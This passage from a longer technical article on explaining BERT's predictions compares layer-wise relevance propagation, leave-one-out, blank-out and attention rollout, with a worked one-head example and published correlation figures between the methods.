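In BERT, whether a token's score includes the relevance of its position depends on where the researcher reads the scores. Ali and colleagues read them at the vectors that combine word and position embeddings, so their token scores included the relevance of positions. Calculating relevance separately for the two embeddings helps distinguish what a word contributed from what its place in the sentence contributed.

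The change is larger for models such as Llama, which encode positions by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. CP-LRP can't attribute anything to these rotations because it sends no relevance through queries and keys, so Bakish and colleagues build on AttnLRP. Their full method also drops all negative contributions before it sums a token's score, so the score is no longer a signed share of the logit, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance. Bakish and colleagues report modest improvements over AttnLRP in removal tests on Llama models, but the benefit for BERT remains uncertain.

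### Software and cost

Applying the rules once required special software that replaced every layer's backward calculation. LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP, still offers such an explicit version but describes it as slow. On BERT-base, Arras and colleagues' version with `detach()` ran 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as LXT's explicit version. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same form of AttnLRP, with a single modified backward pass, to measure which inputs affect a Transformer's forecasts.

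Both approaches require code changes for each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which instead works on the graph of basic operations that PyTorch and similar libraries record during the forward pass. It attaches to each operation the extra information LRP needs, then moves backwards from the output. An operation normally distributes its relevance once it has received all the relevance from later operations.

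Sometimes the algorithm passes on a placeholder, called a promise, instead of relevance. For each operation that the promise reaches, the algorithm records how to repeat the forward calculation and how to distribute relevance, so it can complete the distribution when it resolves the promise. This makes the method less dependent on a particular architecture, but the user still has to choose a suitable rule for each operation.

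LRP takes much less compute than leave-one-out, which needs an extra forward pass for each token. Ali and colleagues measured an average of 0.012 seconds for a CP-LRP explanation on SST-2, compared with 0.017 for Gradient × Input and 0.024 for a prediction. CP-LRP is faster than Gradient × Input because the detached parts need no gradients. The explanation times apparently exclude the forward pass, so a prediction with its CP-LRP scores would take about 0.036 seconds.

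At the same speed, leave-one-out would take about 0.5 seconds for a 20-token review, 14 times as long as LRP. The gap grows with the length of the text, because LRP needs one forward and one backward pass however long the text is.

LRP uses more memory than removing one token at a time, because its backward pass needs every layer's values from the forward pass. Checkpointing reduces this by storing only some of the values and recalculating the rest, which requires a second forward pass. According to Achtibat and colleagues, memory use with checkpointing grows with the square root of the number of layers, whereas the memory for removing one token at a time doesn't grow with depth.

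Leave-one-out can score tokens for every class from one set of forward passes, because each pass produces the logits of all classes. LRP needs a separate backward pass for each class, which adds little computation for sentiment classification but a lot for a task with hundreds of labels.

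## What do the methods say about the same sentence?

Leave-one-out, blank-out, attention rollout and LRP can assign the same word scores that differ in sign as well as size. This can happen even with a single attention head, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### One attention head by hand

In this invented example, the [CLS] position attends to three words, "superb", "slow" and "watchable", and the head's output is the logit for the positive class. Before normalisation the words have weights of 5, 2 and 3, so their attention weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Each word's value is a single number: +2 for "superb", −1 for "slow" and +1 for "watchable". The output is:

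$$y = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.1$$

The methods score "superb" as follows:

- **Leave-one-out** hides the word with the attention mask. The unnormalised weights of 2 and 3 for the other words become attention weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the output falls to 0.2. The score is 0.90.
- **Blank-out** puts a placeholder in the word's position. If the placeholder has an unnormalised weight of 2 and a value of 0, the output falls to (0 − 2 + 3)/7, or about 0.14. The score is 0.96.
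- **CP-LRP** treats the attention weights as constants, so the score is the weight times the value, 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.
- **Attention rollout** ignores the values and halves the attention weight to make room for the residual connection. The score is 0.25.

The same calculations for the other two words give this table:

| Method | "superb" | "slow" | "watchable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (attention mask) | 0.90 | −0.53 | −0.04 | 0.33 |
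| Blank-out | 0.96 | −0.20 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| CP-LRP | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Attention rollout (one layer) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Only the CP-LRP scores add up to the logit. The rollout scores add up to 0.5 because the identity matrix gives the other half to [CLS]. AttnLRP is missing from the table because the attention weights don't determine its scores. Unnormalised weights of 10, 4 and 6 would give the same attention weights from different softmax inputs, and AttnLRP's softmax rule multiplies by those inputs.

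All four methods rank "superb" first, "watchable" second and "slow" last by signed score. By absolute score, leave-one-out ranks "slow" second, far ahead of "watchable". Leave-one-out also gives "watchable" a slightly negative effect on the logit, while blank-out and CP-LRP give it a positive one.

### Why "watchable" changes sign

The leave-one-out scores follow from a short formula. Let $A_i$ be the attention weight of token $i$ and $v_i$ its value. Hiding the token removes $A_i v_i$ from the output, and the softmax then scales up the remaining weights by dividing them by $1 - A_i$. The new output is:

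$$y_{\setminus i} = \frac{y - A_i v_i}{1 - A_i}$$

Subtracting this from the original output gives the score:

$$a_i = y - y_{\setminus i} = \frac{A_i \left(v_i - y\right)}{1 - A_i}$$

The sign of a token's score depends on whether its value is above or below $y$, the weighted average of all the values. "Watchable" has a value of 1 and the average is 1.1, so its score is 0.3 × (−0.1)/0.7, or about −0.04. When the word is removed, its attention goes to "superb" and "slow", whose weighted average is 1.14. The output rises slightly because the head loses a mildly positive word and attends more to a very positive one.

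CP-LRP compares the value with zero instead, so any word with a positive value gets a positive score. Neither score is wrong. The leave-one-out score correctly measures how masking the word changes the output, but a reader who sees a negative score might wrongly conclude that "watchable" is evidence against a positive review.

The leave-one-out scores, each multiplied by $1 - A_i$, sum to zero because the differences from a weighted average cancel. So unless all the values are equal, at least one token in the head must have a negative score, even if every word in the review is praise. This doesn't hold exactly in a full BERT model, because the residual connections, the other heads and the later layers also affect the logit, and some of the attention goes to [CLS] and [SEP], which leave-one-out doesn't normally score.

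The difference $v_i - y$ also appears in the gradient of an attention head, which Ali and colleagues derive to explain why Gradient × Input breaks conservation. If the softmax input of token $i$ increases slightly, the output changes at a rate of $A_i(v_i - y)$. Leave-one-out divides this rate by $1 - A_i$ because it removes the token's attention entirely instead of changing it slightly. CP-LRP omits this term.

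For blank-out, the placeholder matters as well. If $e_i$ is the token's unnormalised weight, $S$ the sum of all the unnormalised weights, and $p$ and $u$ the placeholder's unnormalised weight and value, the score is:

$$a_i = \frac{e_i (v_i - y) - p\,(u - y)}{S - e_i + p}$$

With $p = 0$, this is the leave-one-out formula. The placeholder in the example has a value of 0, which is further below the average than the value of "watchable". Replacing the word therefore lowers the output, so the score is positive. Any placeholder with a value of 0 and an unnormalised weight above about 0.27 would give a positive score.

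Changing the placeholder's value from 0 to 1.5 would reverse the sign again, giving "watchable" a score of −0.12. A small blank-out score may therefore reflect the placeholder more than the word.

Blank-out and CP-LRP both give "slow" a score of −0.2 because the placeholder happens to have the same unnormalised weight as the word. Replacing the word therefore leaves the other attention weights unchanged and only sets the word's value to 0.

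### A fair comparison on a real model

In a real model, methods can also appear to disagree because the researcher has set them up differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a short protocol for ruling this out. The researcher checks that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, compares their baselines and definitions of an absent feature, and measures any approximation error. The disagreement is substantive only if all of these match.

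Adapted to a BERT classifier, a comparison on one sentence could run as follows:

1. Load one fine-tuned checkpoint, switch off dropout and use this model for every method.
2. Choose one target score, normally the logit of the predicted class, and record the same logit after every removal.
3. Write down the removal operation, the placeholder and the LRP rules.
4. Add up the scores of the pieces of each word.
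5. Decide how to treat [CLS] and [SEP], and report the scores they received.
6. Compare signed scores only with signed scores, or take absolute values for every method.
7. Apply the same normalisation to all the scores, or none.

You et al. followed several of these steps. They used one publicly available BERT-base checkpoint for SST-2 and another for IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. To save computation on IMDB, they plotted the removal curves with blocks of 16 consecutive tokens, so those curves test a coarser unit than the single-token scores.

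**Word pieces.** In the earlier review "a flightless comedy", the leave-one-out scores of "flight" and "##less" add up to 3.3, but removing the whole word could have a larger or smaller effect. LRP and rollout only produce scores for pieces, so adding up the piece scores treats all the methods alike. A researcher who mainly wants to know the effect of removing the word should also report the effect of removing both pieces together.

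**Special tokens.** [CLS] and [SEP] can receive large scores from some methods and none from others. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared rollout with Integrated Gradients on a DistilBERT classifier for SST-2. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. In a positive review, it highlighted "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout gave more weight to [CLS] and structural tokens.

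Most of such a [CLS] score must come from paths that use the attention weights at least once. The identity matrix contributes 0.5 in the one-layer example, but DistilBERT has six layers, so a path that uses only residual connections has a weight of $0.5^6$, or about 0.016.

Kancharla considers Integrated Gradients more faithful, but judged faithfulness partly by whether the highlighted words would plausibly influence the prediction, which is close to testing plausibility. This criterion also counts against a method that shows [CLS] receiving a lot of attention, even if that is accurate.

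Leaving out the special tokens makes the word scores easier to compare, but it changes what they mean. In the earlier two-layer rollout example, [CLS], "good" and "film" scored 0.435, 0.3425 and 0.2225. Without [CLS], the rescaled scores are 0.61 for "good" and 0.39 for "film", and the reader can no longer see that [CLS] scored highest. An LRP explanation without special tokens likewise omits the relevance those tokens received. This can matter for other decomposition methods too. In heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B, a generative model, Arras and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit highlighted both the subject of the sentence and the special token at the start of the text, whereas AttnLRP concentrated on the subject.

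A high correlation can hide differences in sign. In the one-head example, the leave-one-out and rollout scores have a Pearson correlation above 0.999, although rollout gives all three words positive scores and leave-one-out gives two of them negative ones. The correlation is high because Pearson's formula subtracts each method's average score first. If we rank the words by absolute score, the Spearman correlation between the two methods drops from 1 to 0.5, because "slow" and "watchable" trade places.

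Three words are too few for these figures to be statistically meaningful, but they show that the treatment of signs can determine the result. Absolute values are suitable for measuring how much a word matters, and rollout can at least be used for this.

Researchers often normalise scores by dividing them by their sum, so that each explanation adds up to 1. This works for rollout, whose scores are never negative, but signed scores can nearly cancel, leaving a sum close to zero. Suppose three words score 2.0, −1.5 and −0.4. Their sum is 0.1, so the normalised scores are 20, −15 and −4. If the last word scored −0.6 instead, the sum would be −0.1 and every normalised score would change sign, giving −20, 15 and 6.

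The next table shows a milder version of the problem in the one-head example. Each cell lists the scores for "superb", "slow" and "watchable".

| Method | Divided by the sum | Divided by the sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2.71, −1.58, −0.13 | 0.61, −0.36, −0.03 |
| Blank-out | 0.99, −0.21, 0.22 | 0.70, −0.15, 0.15 |
| CP-LRP | 0.91, −0.18, 0.27 | 0.67, −0.13, 0.20 |
| Attention rollout | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 |

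Before normalisation, the leave-one-out score of "slow" was 2.6 times as large as its CP-LRP score. Dividing each method's scores by their sum raises this ratio to 8.7, only because the leave-one-out scores have a smaller total. Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids this and preserves the signs. Leave-one-out, blank-out and CP-LRP scores are all in logits, so these three can be compared without normalisation.

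You and colleagues normalised every set of scores to add up to 1 before calculating Pearson correlations within each sentence. This does not affect a correlation if both sums are positive, however small. But if one of the sums is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign of the correlation.

Even a careful setup can't make the methods completely comparable. Rollout has no baseline and no way to represent an absent token, so it can't fully meet Sarpong and Commey's conditions for a substantive disagreement with leave-one-out. They would say that methods that calculate different quantities needn't agree, which is fair given the definitions. But a difference in ranking still matters, because people use all of these scores to decide which words a model relied on.

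### Published heatmaps of single sentences

Several papers show heatmaps from different methods for the same sentence. The three below are only partial comparisons, because none includes leave-one-out or blank-out together with both rollout and LRP.

Ali and colleagues show the scores of several methods for a positive film-review sentence from SST-2, which their model classified as positive. Red marks words that support the prediction and blue marks words that oppose it, though last-layer attention, attention flow and rollout produce no negative scores. Most of the methods highlight "best" and "virtues". Last-layer attention also strongly highlights "eastwood", which CP-LRP colours only faintly.

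Ali and colleagues treat the emphasis on "eastwood" as a sign of overconfidence in names and prefer the CP-LRP heatmap because it highlights words that indicate positive sentiment more generally. However, the model may really have used the name, as DistilBERT apparently did with other names in their analysis. Hiding "eastwood" with the attention mask and recording the logit would have tested this more directly than judging whether the word should matter.

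Ali and colleagues also used a classifier that took its tokenizer and initial embeddings from BERT, rather than a standard fine-tuned BERT. It reached 81.3% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 93.5% for BERT-base. The heatmap may therefore not carry over to a stronger model, which could depend less on individual words.

Wu and Ong applied four methods to a sentence from SST-5, a version of the film-review data with five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". BERT-base correctly classified the sentence as "very negative". The plain gradient and Gradient × Input gave similar heatmaps that focused on a few words. LRP spread its scores more widely and highlighted all the strongly emotional words, while attention tracing highlighted irrelevant words.

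Two of these methods differ from the versions in the one-head example. Attention tracing distributes a score through the attention weights but ignores the residual connections, so it resembles rollout without the identity matrix. The LRP scores come from an older set of rules, LRP-αβ, which Wu and Ong extended to BERT's other layers with a first-order approximation. The heatmap is therefore not evidence about standard rollout or CP-LRP.

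The heatmap is also unsigned, so praise and complaint in the same sentence would have the same colour.

Abnar and Zuidema compared raw attention, rollout and attention flow on sentences from their task of predicting whether a verb is singular or plural. The model correctly predicted a singular verb after "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a singular proper noun. Raw attention was nearly uniform in the upper layers, but rollout and attention flow gave relatively high scores to both "article" and "systems".

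The scores have no sign, so they don't show whether a word favours a singular or a plural verb. Readers have to infer from English grammar that "article" presumably favours a singular verb and the misleading noun "systems" a plural one.

The model misclassified another sentence, "here the NNS differ in that the female", where NNS stands for a plural noun. Both methods gave a relatively high score to "NNS", although it isn't the subject of the missing verb. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that this explains the error.

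Abnar and Zuidema also changed the input to check these interpretations. Replacing "article" with "articles" reversed the first prediction, and replacing "NNS" with "NNP" reversed the second. These results show that the model depended on the number of each noun, and they don't rely on attention weights or a reader's intuition. Replacing a word this way is also a stricter form of blank-out, because the new word is realistic and points to the opposite answer. But they do not describe the same test for "systems", so its high score in the first sentence lacks this support.

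In another example, pre-trained BERT fills in the missing pronoun in "The author talked to Sara about [MASK] book". Abnar and Zuidema compared the attention from [MASK] to "author" and "Sara" with the probabilities of "his" and "her". Rollout and attention flow both matched BERT's preferred pronoun, while raw attention varied between layers and disagreed with the prediction in the last layer. In the earlier example about Mary and John, only attention flow matched the prediction, so the two sentences give different impressions of rollout.

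### What a single heatmap cannot show

A heatmap gives each word one colour, but a word's effect can depend on which other words are present. In the one-head example, hiding "watchable" raises the output from 1.10 to 1.14, so a leave-one-out heatmap would leave the word almost blank. If "superb" is already hidden, hiding "watchable" lowers the output from 0.2 to −1, which gives the word a score of 1.2. Sarpong and Commey describe the neglect of such interactions as the main difficulty in scoring a text's tokens.

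The colours may also depend on how the scores are displayed. If each heatmap gives its own strongest score the darkest colour, a logit of 0.2 and a logit of 6 can produce the same picture. Sarpong and Commey therefore want authors to report whether they took absolute values, normalised the scores or cut off small ones.

They also warn against reading attribution scores as causes, and they reject even the statement that a feature "caused the prediction". This seems too strict for leave-one-out, which is an experiment that hides a token and measures how the model's output changes. But no heatmap can show whether slow films get worse reviews in general, because the scores describe the classifier's behaviour, not the reviewers'.

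Examples in papers may be unrepresentative too. Arras and colleagues report that they chose their heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B by taking the five sentences with the largest difference between the logits of the two verb forms. A fixed rule prevents authors from picking the sentences that make their method look best, but this one selects the model's most confident predictions. The heatmaps might look different for sentences where the two logits were closer.

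Wu and Ong's data show how misleading one sentence can be. They averaged each word's scores over a random sample of 2,000 SST-5 sentences and listed the five highest-scoring words that occurred at least five times:

| Method | Five highest-scoring words |
|---|---|
| Gradient | mess, disturbing, slick, fine, laugh |
| Gradient × Input | mess, slick, disturbing, fine, miss |
| LRP | repetitive, lacks, anything, hilarious, thriller |
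| Attention tracing | repetitive, in, disturbing, lacks, stupid |

Judging the methods by these word lists would produce a different ranking than judging them by the heatmap. Attention tracing highlighted irrelevant words in the heatmap, but four of its top five words here express a judgement. LRP looked best in the heatmap, yet its list includes "anything" and "thriller". However, averages over as few as five occurrences are unreliable, and sensible words are evidence only that a method's attributions are plausible.

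The scores also change when the same model is fine-tuned again. Wu and Ong trained a second BERT for each dataset from a different random start and correlated its scores with those of the first. On SST-5, the Pearson correlation was 0.91 for both the gradient and Gradient × Input, 0.89 for LRP and 0.85 for attention tracing. On Yelp-5, a set of longer restaurant reviews, the correlations fell to 0.83 for the gradient, 0.86 for Gradient × Input, 0.79 for LRP and 0.73 for attention tracing.

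Wu and Ong conclude that the random start has only a limited effect, but at a correlation of 0.73, the scores from one training run account for only about half of the variance in the scores from the other. Two published heatmaps may therefore differ partly because they come from different checkpoints, even if the sentence, training data and attribution method are the same.

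## How closely do the methods agree across many sentences?

In tests on BERT-base by You and colleagues, CP-LRP scores had an average correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out scores on short film reviews and 0.26 on long ones. The figures for attention rollout were 0.08 and 0.04. Abnar and Zuidema had earlier found a correlation of 0.71 between rollout and blank-out, but on a small network trained for a single grammatical task. The two papers also used different measures of agreement, which can give very different results for the same scores.

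### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two methods score the five words of the review "superb family film from Denmark":

| Method | "superb" | "family" | "film" | "from" | "Denmark" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

**Pearson's correlation** compares the scores themselves. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two scores of token $i$, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are each method's average, it is:

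$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.99, because both methods give "superb" a far higher score than the other words.

**Spearman's correlation** is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. With $n$ tokens, no ties and a difference of $d_i$ between the two ranks of token $i$, it simplifies to:

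$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Method A ranks the words 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and method B ranks them 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. The squared differences add up to 20, so $\rho$ is 1 − 120/120 = 0.

**Kendall's τ** is the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here the methods agree on the four pairs that include "superb" and disagree on the other six, so τ is −0.2. A τ of 0.1 means the methods order 55% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

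**Top-k agreement** is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that two methods have in common. In the example, it is 1 for $k = 1$, 0.5 for $k = 2$ and 0.33 for $k = 3$.

A and B agree on which word mattered most. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations don't reflect this because they give the order of the four tiny scores as much weight as the position of "superb".

The opposite can also happen. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows two sets of scores with a Pearson correlation of −0.83 and a Spearman correlation of 1.00. The paper ranks scores by absolute size, so a token that strongly supports a class gets the same rank as one that opposes it equally strongly. It also describes stricter versions of top-k agreement that count a token only if its sign, its exact rank or both match.

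Top-k agreement depends heavily on $k$. Two random selections of $k$ tokens from an $n$-token sentence share, on average, a fraction $k/n$ of their selected tokens. For a 21-token sentence, that is 19% with $k = 4$ and 48% with $k = 10$.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, studied this effect with a DistilBERT classifier for sentence pairs. For each token in at least one method's top $k$, they calculate the share of methods that include it. Agreement@k is the average of these shares. In the example with $k = 2$, "superb" gets 1, while "family" and "Denmark" get 0.5 each, so agreement@2 is 0.67. With two methods, agreement@k can't fall below 0.5, even if their selections don't overlap.

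Among the six methods that Kamp and colleagues tested, agreement rose with $k$ for most pairs. They then let $k$ vary by selecting only tokens that scored above both of their neighbours and above the sentence's average. This selected an average of 4.5 tokens for one method and 7.3 for another, and raised the agreement of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input with the other methods. The attribution scores had not changed, so some of the earlier disagreement came from requiring every method to select the same number of tokens.

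The correlation between two methods on a single short sentence is unreliable. For two unrelated rankings of 20 tokens, Spearman's correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.23 and Kendall's about 0.16, so values of 0.2 or more often occur by chance. The comparisons below therefore use averages over hundreds of sentences, which are much more reliable.

### Rollout and blank-out on a small network

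Abnar and Zuidema calculated Spearman correlations for 2,000 test sentences from their verb-number task. Their six-layer network had eight heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. The table shows the average correlation between the blank-out scores and the [CLS] position's attention at each layer. Rollout and attention flow combine the attention in that layer with the attention in all the layers below it.

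| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow agree with blank-out much better than raw attention does. Their correlation with blank-out also varies less between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow, compared with 0.39 for raw attention. Raw attention must therefore have correlated negatively with blank-out in many sentences.

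However, raw attention in the first layer reaches 0.69. In this network, one layer's attention weights predict the blank-out ranking almost as well as rollout through all six layers.

The first column also shows how much special tokens can affect the results. Mixing the attention matrix with the identity halves every weight in the [CLS] row, then adds 0.5 to the weight of [CLS]. After one layer, rollout therefore ranks all the other tokens exactly as raw attention does, yet its correlation is 0.32 instead of 0.69. The difference must come from the rank of [CLS], so the correlations must have included this token.

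One token can have this much influence in a short sentence. If two rankings of ten tokens are identical, with [CLS] last, moving [CLS] to first in one of them lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.45. Some of rollout's rise from 0.32 to 0.71 may therefore reflect the shrinking share of [CLS] in deeper layers, rather than a better ranking of the words.

### Why 0.71 doesn't carry over to BERT

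Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT on 100 sentences from SST-2, using input gradients instead of blank-out as the reference. At the last layer, the average correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The standard deviation between sentences was about 0.2, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.02, so the advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention is small and uncertain.

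The change of reference explains only part of the drop. On the verb-number network, rollout had a correlation of 0.54 with input gradients, so the figure falls from 0.54 to 0.13 even when the reference stays the same. Results for BERT-base are no better:

| Source | Model and task | Reference scores | Correlation with rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and Zuidema | Six-layer network, verb number | Blank-out | 0.71 (Spearman) |
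| Abnar and Zuidema | Six-layer network, verb number | Input gradients | 0.54 (Spearman) |
| Abnar and Zuidema | DistilBERT, SST-2 | Input gradients | 0.13 (Spearman) |
| Modarressi and colleagues | BERT-base, SST-2 | Gradient × Input, unsigned | −0.24 (Spearman) |
| You and colleagues | BERT-base, SST-2 | Leave-one-out | 0.08 (Pearson) |

Several differences between the small network and BERT could explain this. Abnar and Zuidema trained the small network for one task, in which a single noun usually determines the answer, whereas fine-tuned BERT models start from general pre-training. It also has half as many layers as BERT-base and much shorter vectors, and its layers follow the design of GPT-2.

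No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but the task alone is unlikely to be the cause. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, rollout of BERT's raw attention weights correlated slightly negatively with blank-out, even though one word determined the right answer in that task too.

Rollout may also vary too little with the words in BERT's input. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plots rollout matrices for two texts in six models, including the BERT-style encoders BERT-base, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Most of the attention goes to a few unimportant tokens, and the matrices for different sentences are hard to tell apart. Two texts are limited evidence, but if the pattern holds generally, rollout can't agree closely with blank-out scores, which change with the words.

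### Leave-one-out on BERT-base

You et al. compared four methods directly with leave-one-out, using the attention mask and the logit of the predicted class. The table shows the Pearson correlations, calculated within each text and then averaged across texts.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

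Even CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out on SST-2 is only moderate. In a sentence where the correlation is 0.52, a linear fit on the CP-LRP scores would explain 27% of the variance in the leave-one-out scores. In a sentence where AttnLRP's correlation is 0.22, its scores would explain about 5%.

CP-LRP's advantage over the other LRP variant nearly disappears on IMDB. You et al. suggest that longer reviews contain more correlated features. This fits the redundancy problem, because many leave-one-out scores in a long, repetitive review are close to zero and hard for any method to predict. The low correlations on IMDB may therefore be due as much to leave-one-out as to LRP.

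Integrated Gradients scores close to zero on both datasets, although it shares leave-one-out's implementation invariance. Sharing this property evidently doesn't make two methods agree.

Two details of the calculation could lower the correlations. Rollout scores are never negative, so they can't match a strongly negative leave-one-out score. Rollout might correlate better with absolute leave-one-out scores, but that comparison would test only whether it finds influential tokens. The normalisation used by You et al. can reverse the sign of a correlation, which may pull the average towards zero. The averages don't show how often the sign was reversed.

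Pearson's correlation can also hide disagreement about the less important tokens, as in the "superb" example. A correlation of 0.52 may mean that CP-LRP often identifies the one or two tokens with the largest effects, or that its scores match the effects of all the tokens moderately well. Spearman correlations or top-k agreement for the same scores would help distinguish these cases.

### Low agreement among other methods

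Rollout also agrees poorly with methods other than leave-one-out and blank-out. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared it with five alternatives on DistilBERT, and a longer paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), extended the discussion. The five methods were:

- **LIME**, which hides random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs.
- **Integrated Gradients**, which You and colleagues also tested.
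- **DeepLIFT**, which distributes the difference between the network's activations on the baseline and on the real input.
- **Grad-SHAP** and **Deep-SHAP**, which approximate Shapley values by building on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

The comparison didn't include leave-one-out or LRP. Of the five methods it covered, LIME is the most similar to leave-one-out because it also measures how the output changes when tokens are missing.

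Neely and colleagues trained three DistilBERT models from different random seeds on each of five datasets and explained 500 test examples per model. The datasets were SST-2, IMDb, the sentence-pair tasks MNLI and SNLI, and Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The table averages their Kendall correlations between methods, excluding the two pairs in which one method is built on the other. The last two columns show the model's accuracy with its normal attention weights and with equal weights for all tokens.

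| Dataset | Rollout and the other five | The other five among themselves | Accuracy, normal attention | Accuracy, equal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.22 | 0.18 | 77.9% | 59.9% |
| IMDb | 0.19 | 0.11 | 89.0% | 87.9% |
| SNLI | 0.17 | 0.10 | 87.1% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 0.14 | 0.06 | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| SST-2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.11 | | |

An average of 0.11 means that two methods order about 55% of token pairs the same way. Rollout agrees slightly better with the other five methods than they do with each other. If agreement measured quality, rollout would score well, even though it ignores the predicted class and the value vectors.

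One reason for rollout's weak results on SST-2 may be that DistilBERT's attention weights contain little information about how it classifies reviews. Its accuracy there falls by only 1.9 points when every token gets the same attention. On MNLI, where rollout agrees most with the other methods, accuracy falls by 18 points. IMDb doesn't fit this pattern, because equal attention lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points there, yet rollout has its second-highest agreement.

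Even related methods disagree. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet their correlations on DistilBERT range from 0.04 to 0.18. Attention flows have been proved to be Shapley values, so we would also expect them to agree with these two methods, but the correlations range from 0.02 to 0.23. Neely and colleagues left IMDb out of the attention-flow test because its long reviews made the calculation infeasible.

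The methods agreed much more on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, than on DistilBERT. Excluding attention, the methods had an average correlation with each other of 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. For SST-2, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 on the BiLSTM and 0.05 on DistilBERT.

*Position* (2026) also reports low agreement on encoders outside language. It compares five attribution methods on three networks that predict where five proteins bind to DNA, including the BERT-style DNABERT-2. For each network and protein, pairs of methods had low Spearman correlations and shared few of their 20 highest-scoring positions.

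### Is leave-one-out a fair reference?

Researchers have used agreement to test attention since Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). In BiLSTM classifiers, leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with gradient scores than with attention weights. Jain and Wallace took this as evidence against reading attention as an explanation. They acknowledged that rank correlations are noisy, but argued that noise should also have lowered the correlation between leave-one-out and gradient scores.

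In simpler networks, which compute each word's vector without using its neighbours, attention weights agreed much better with leave-one-out. This suggests that the test can detect agreement when the network doesn't mix information between words.

Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a test of validity for three reasons:

1. On DistilBERT, the established methods don't agree with each other either, so there is no consensus for attention to match.
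2. Similar heatmaps can have unrelated rankings. In one review, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", but the average Kendall correlation was only 0.01.
3. There may be no single correct ranking. If two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, neither has to be the more important one.

For BERT-style models, the first reason undermines Jain and Wallace's argument, which depends on the reference methods agreeing with each other. The second is an objection to Kendall's τ rather than to comparing methods, and using Pearson's correlation or top-k agreement would partly address it. The third is the most serious because it would apply to any measure of agreement.

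It also has theoretical support. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements at once, including conservation (also called completeness) and a condition similar to faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey conclude that some disagreement is unavoidable and that researchers should investigate it before drawing conclusions from it.

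You et al. nevertheless have a good argument for using leave-one-out as a reference, because its scores depend only on the model's outputs. A disagreement between CP-LRP and AttnLRP doesn't show which is wrong, but leave-one-out directly measures the effect of masking a token, so its score for that effect is correct by definition.

A method's correlation with leave-one-out therefore measures how well it predicts the effect of hiding each token on its own. This matters to anyone who would use leave-one-out if it took less computation. On SST-2, CP-LRP is a better substitute for leave-one-out than AttnLRP or rollout.

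You et al. go further, calling leave-one-out scores the "ground-truth feature importance". When words are redundant, as in "dull and lifeless", a method that credits both adjectives would correlate poorly with these scores because it describes the model's evidence more fully. You et al. acknowledge that masking can produce inputs unlike the training data.

The reference scores also depend on how a word is removed. On SST-2, Harbecke and Alt found that scores from replacing a word with likely alternatives had correlations of only about 0.5 with scores from deleting it or replacing it with [UNK]. Their model and target score differ from those in You and colleagues' experiment, but both papers calculated Pearson correlations within each sentence and then averaged them. CP-LRP thus agrees with one form of leave-one-out about as well as replacement with likely alternatives agrees with deletion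 or [UNK]. Even a much higher correlation with masking would not guarantee a high correlation with the other removal operations.

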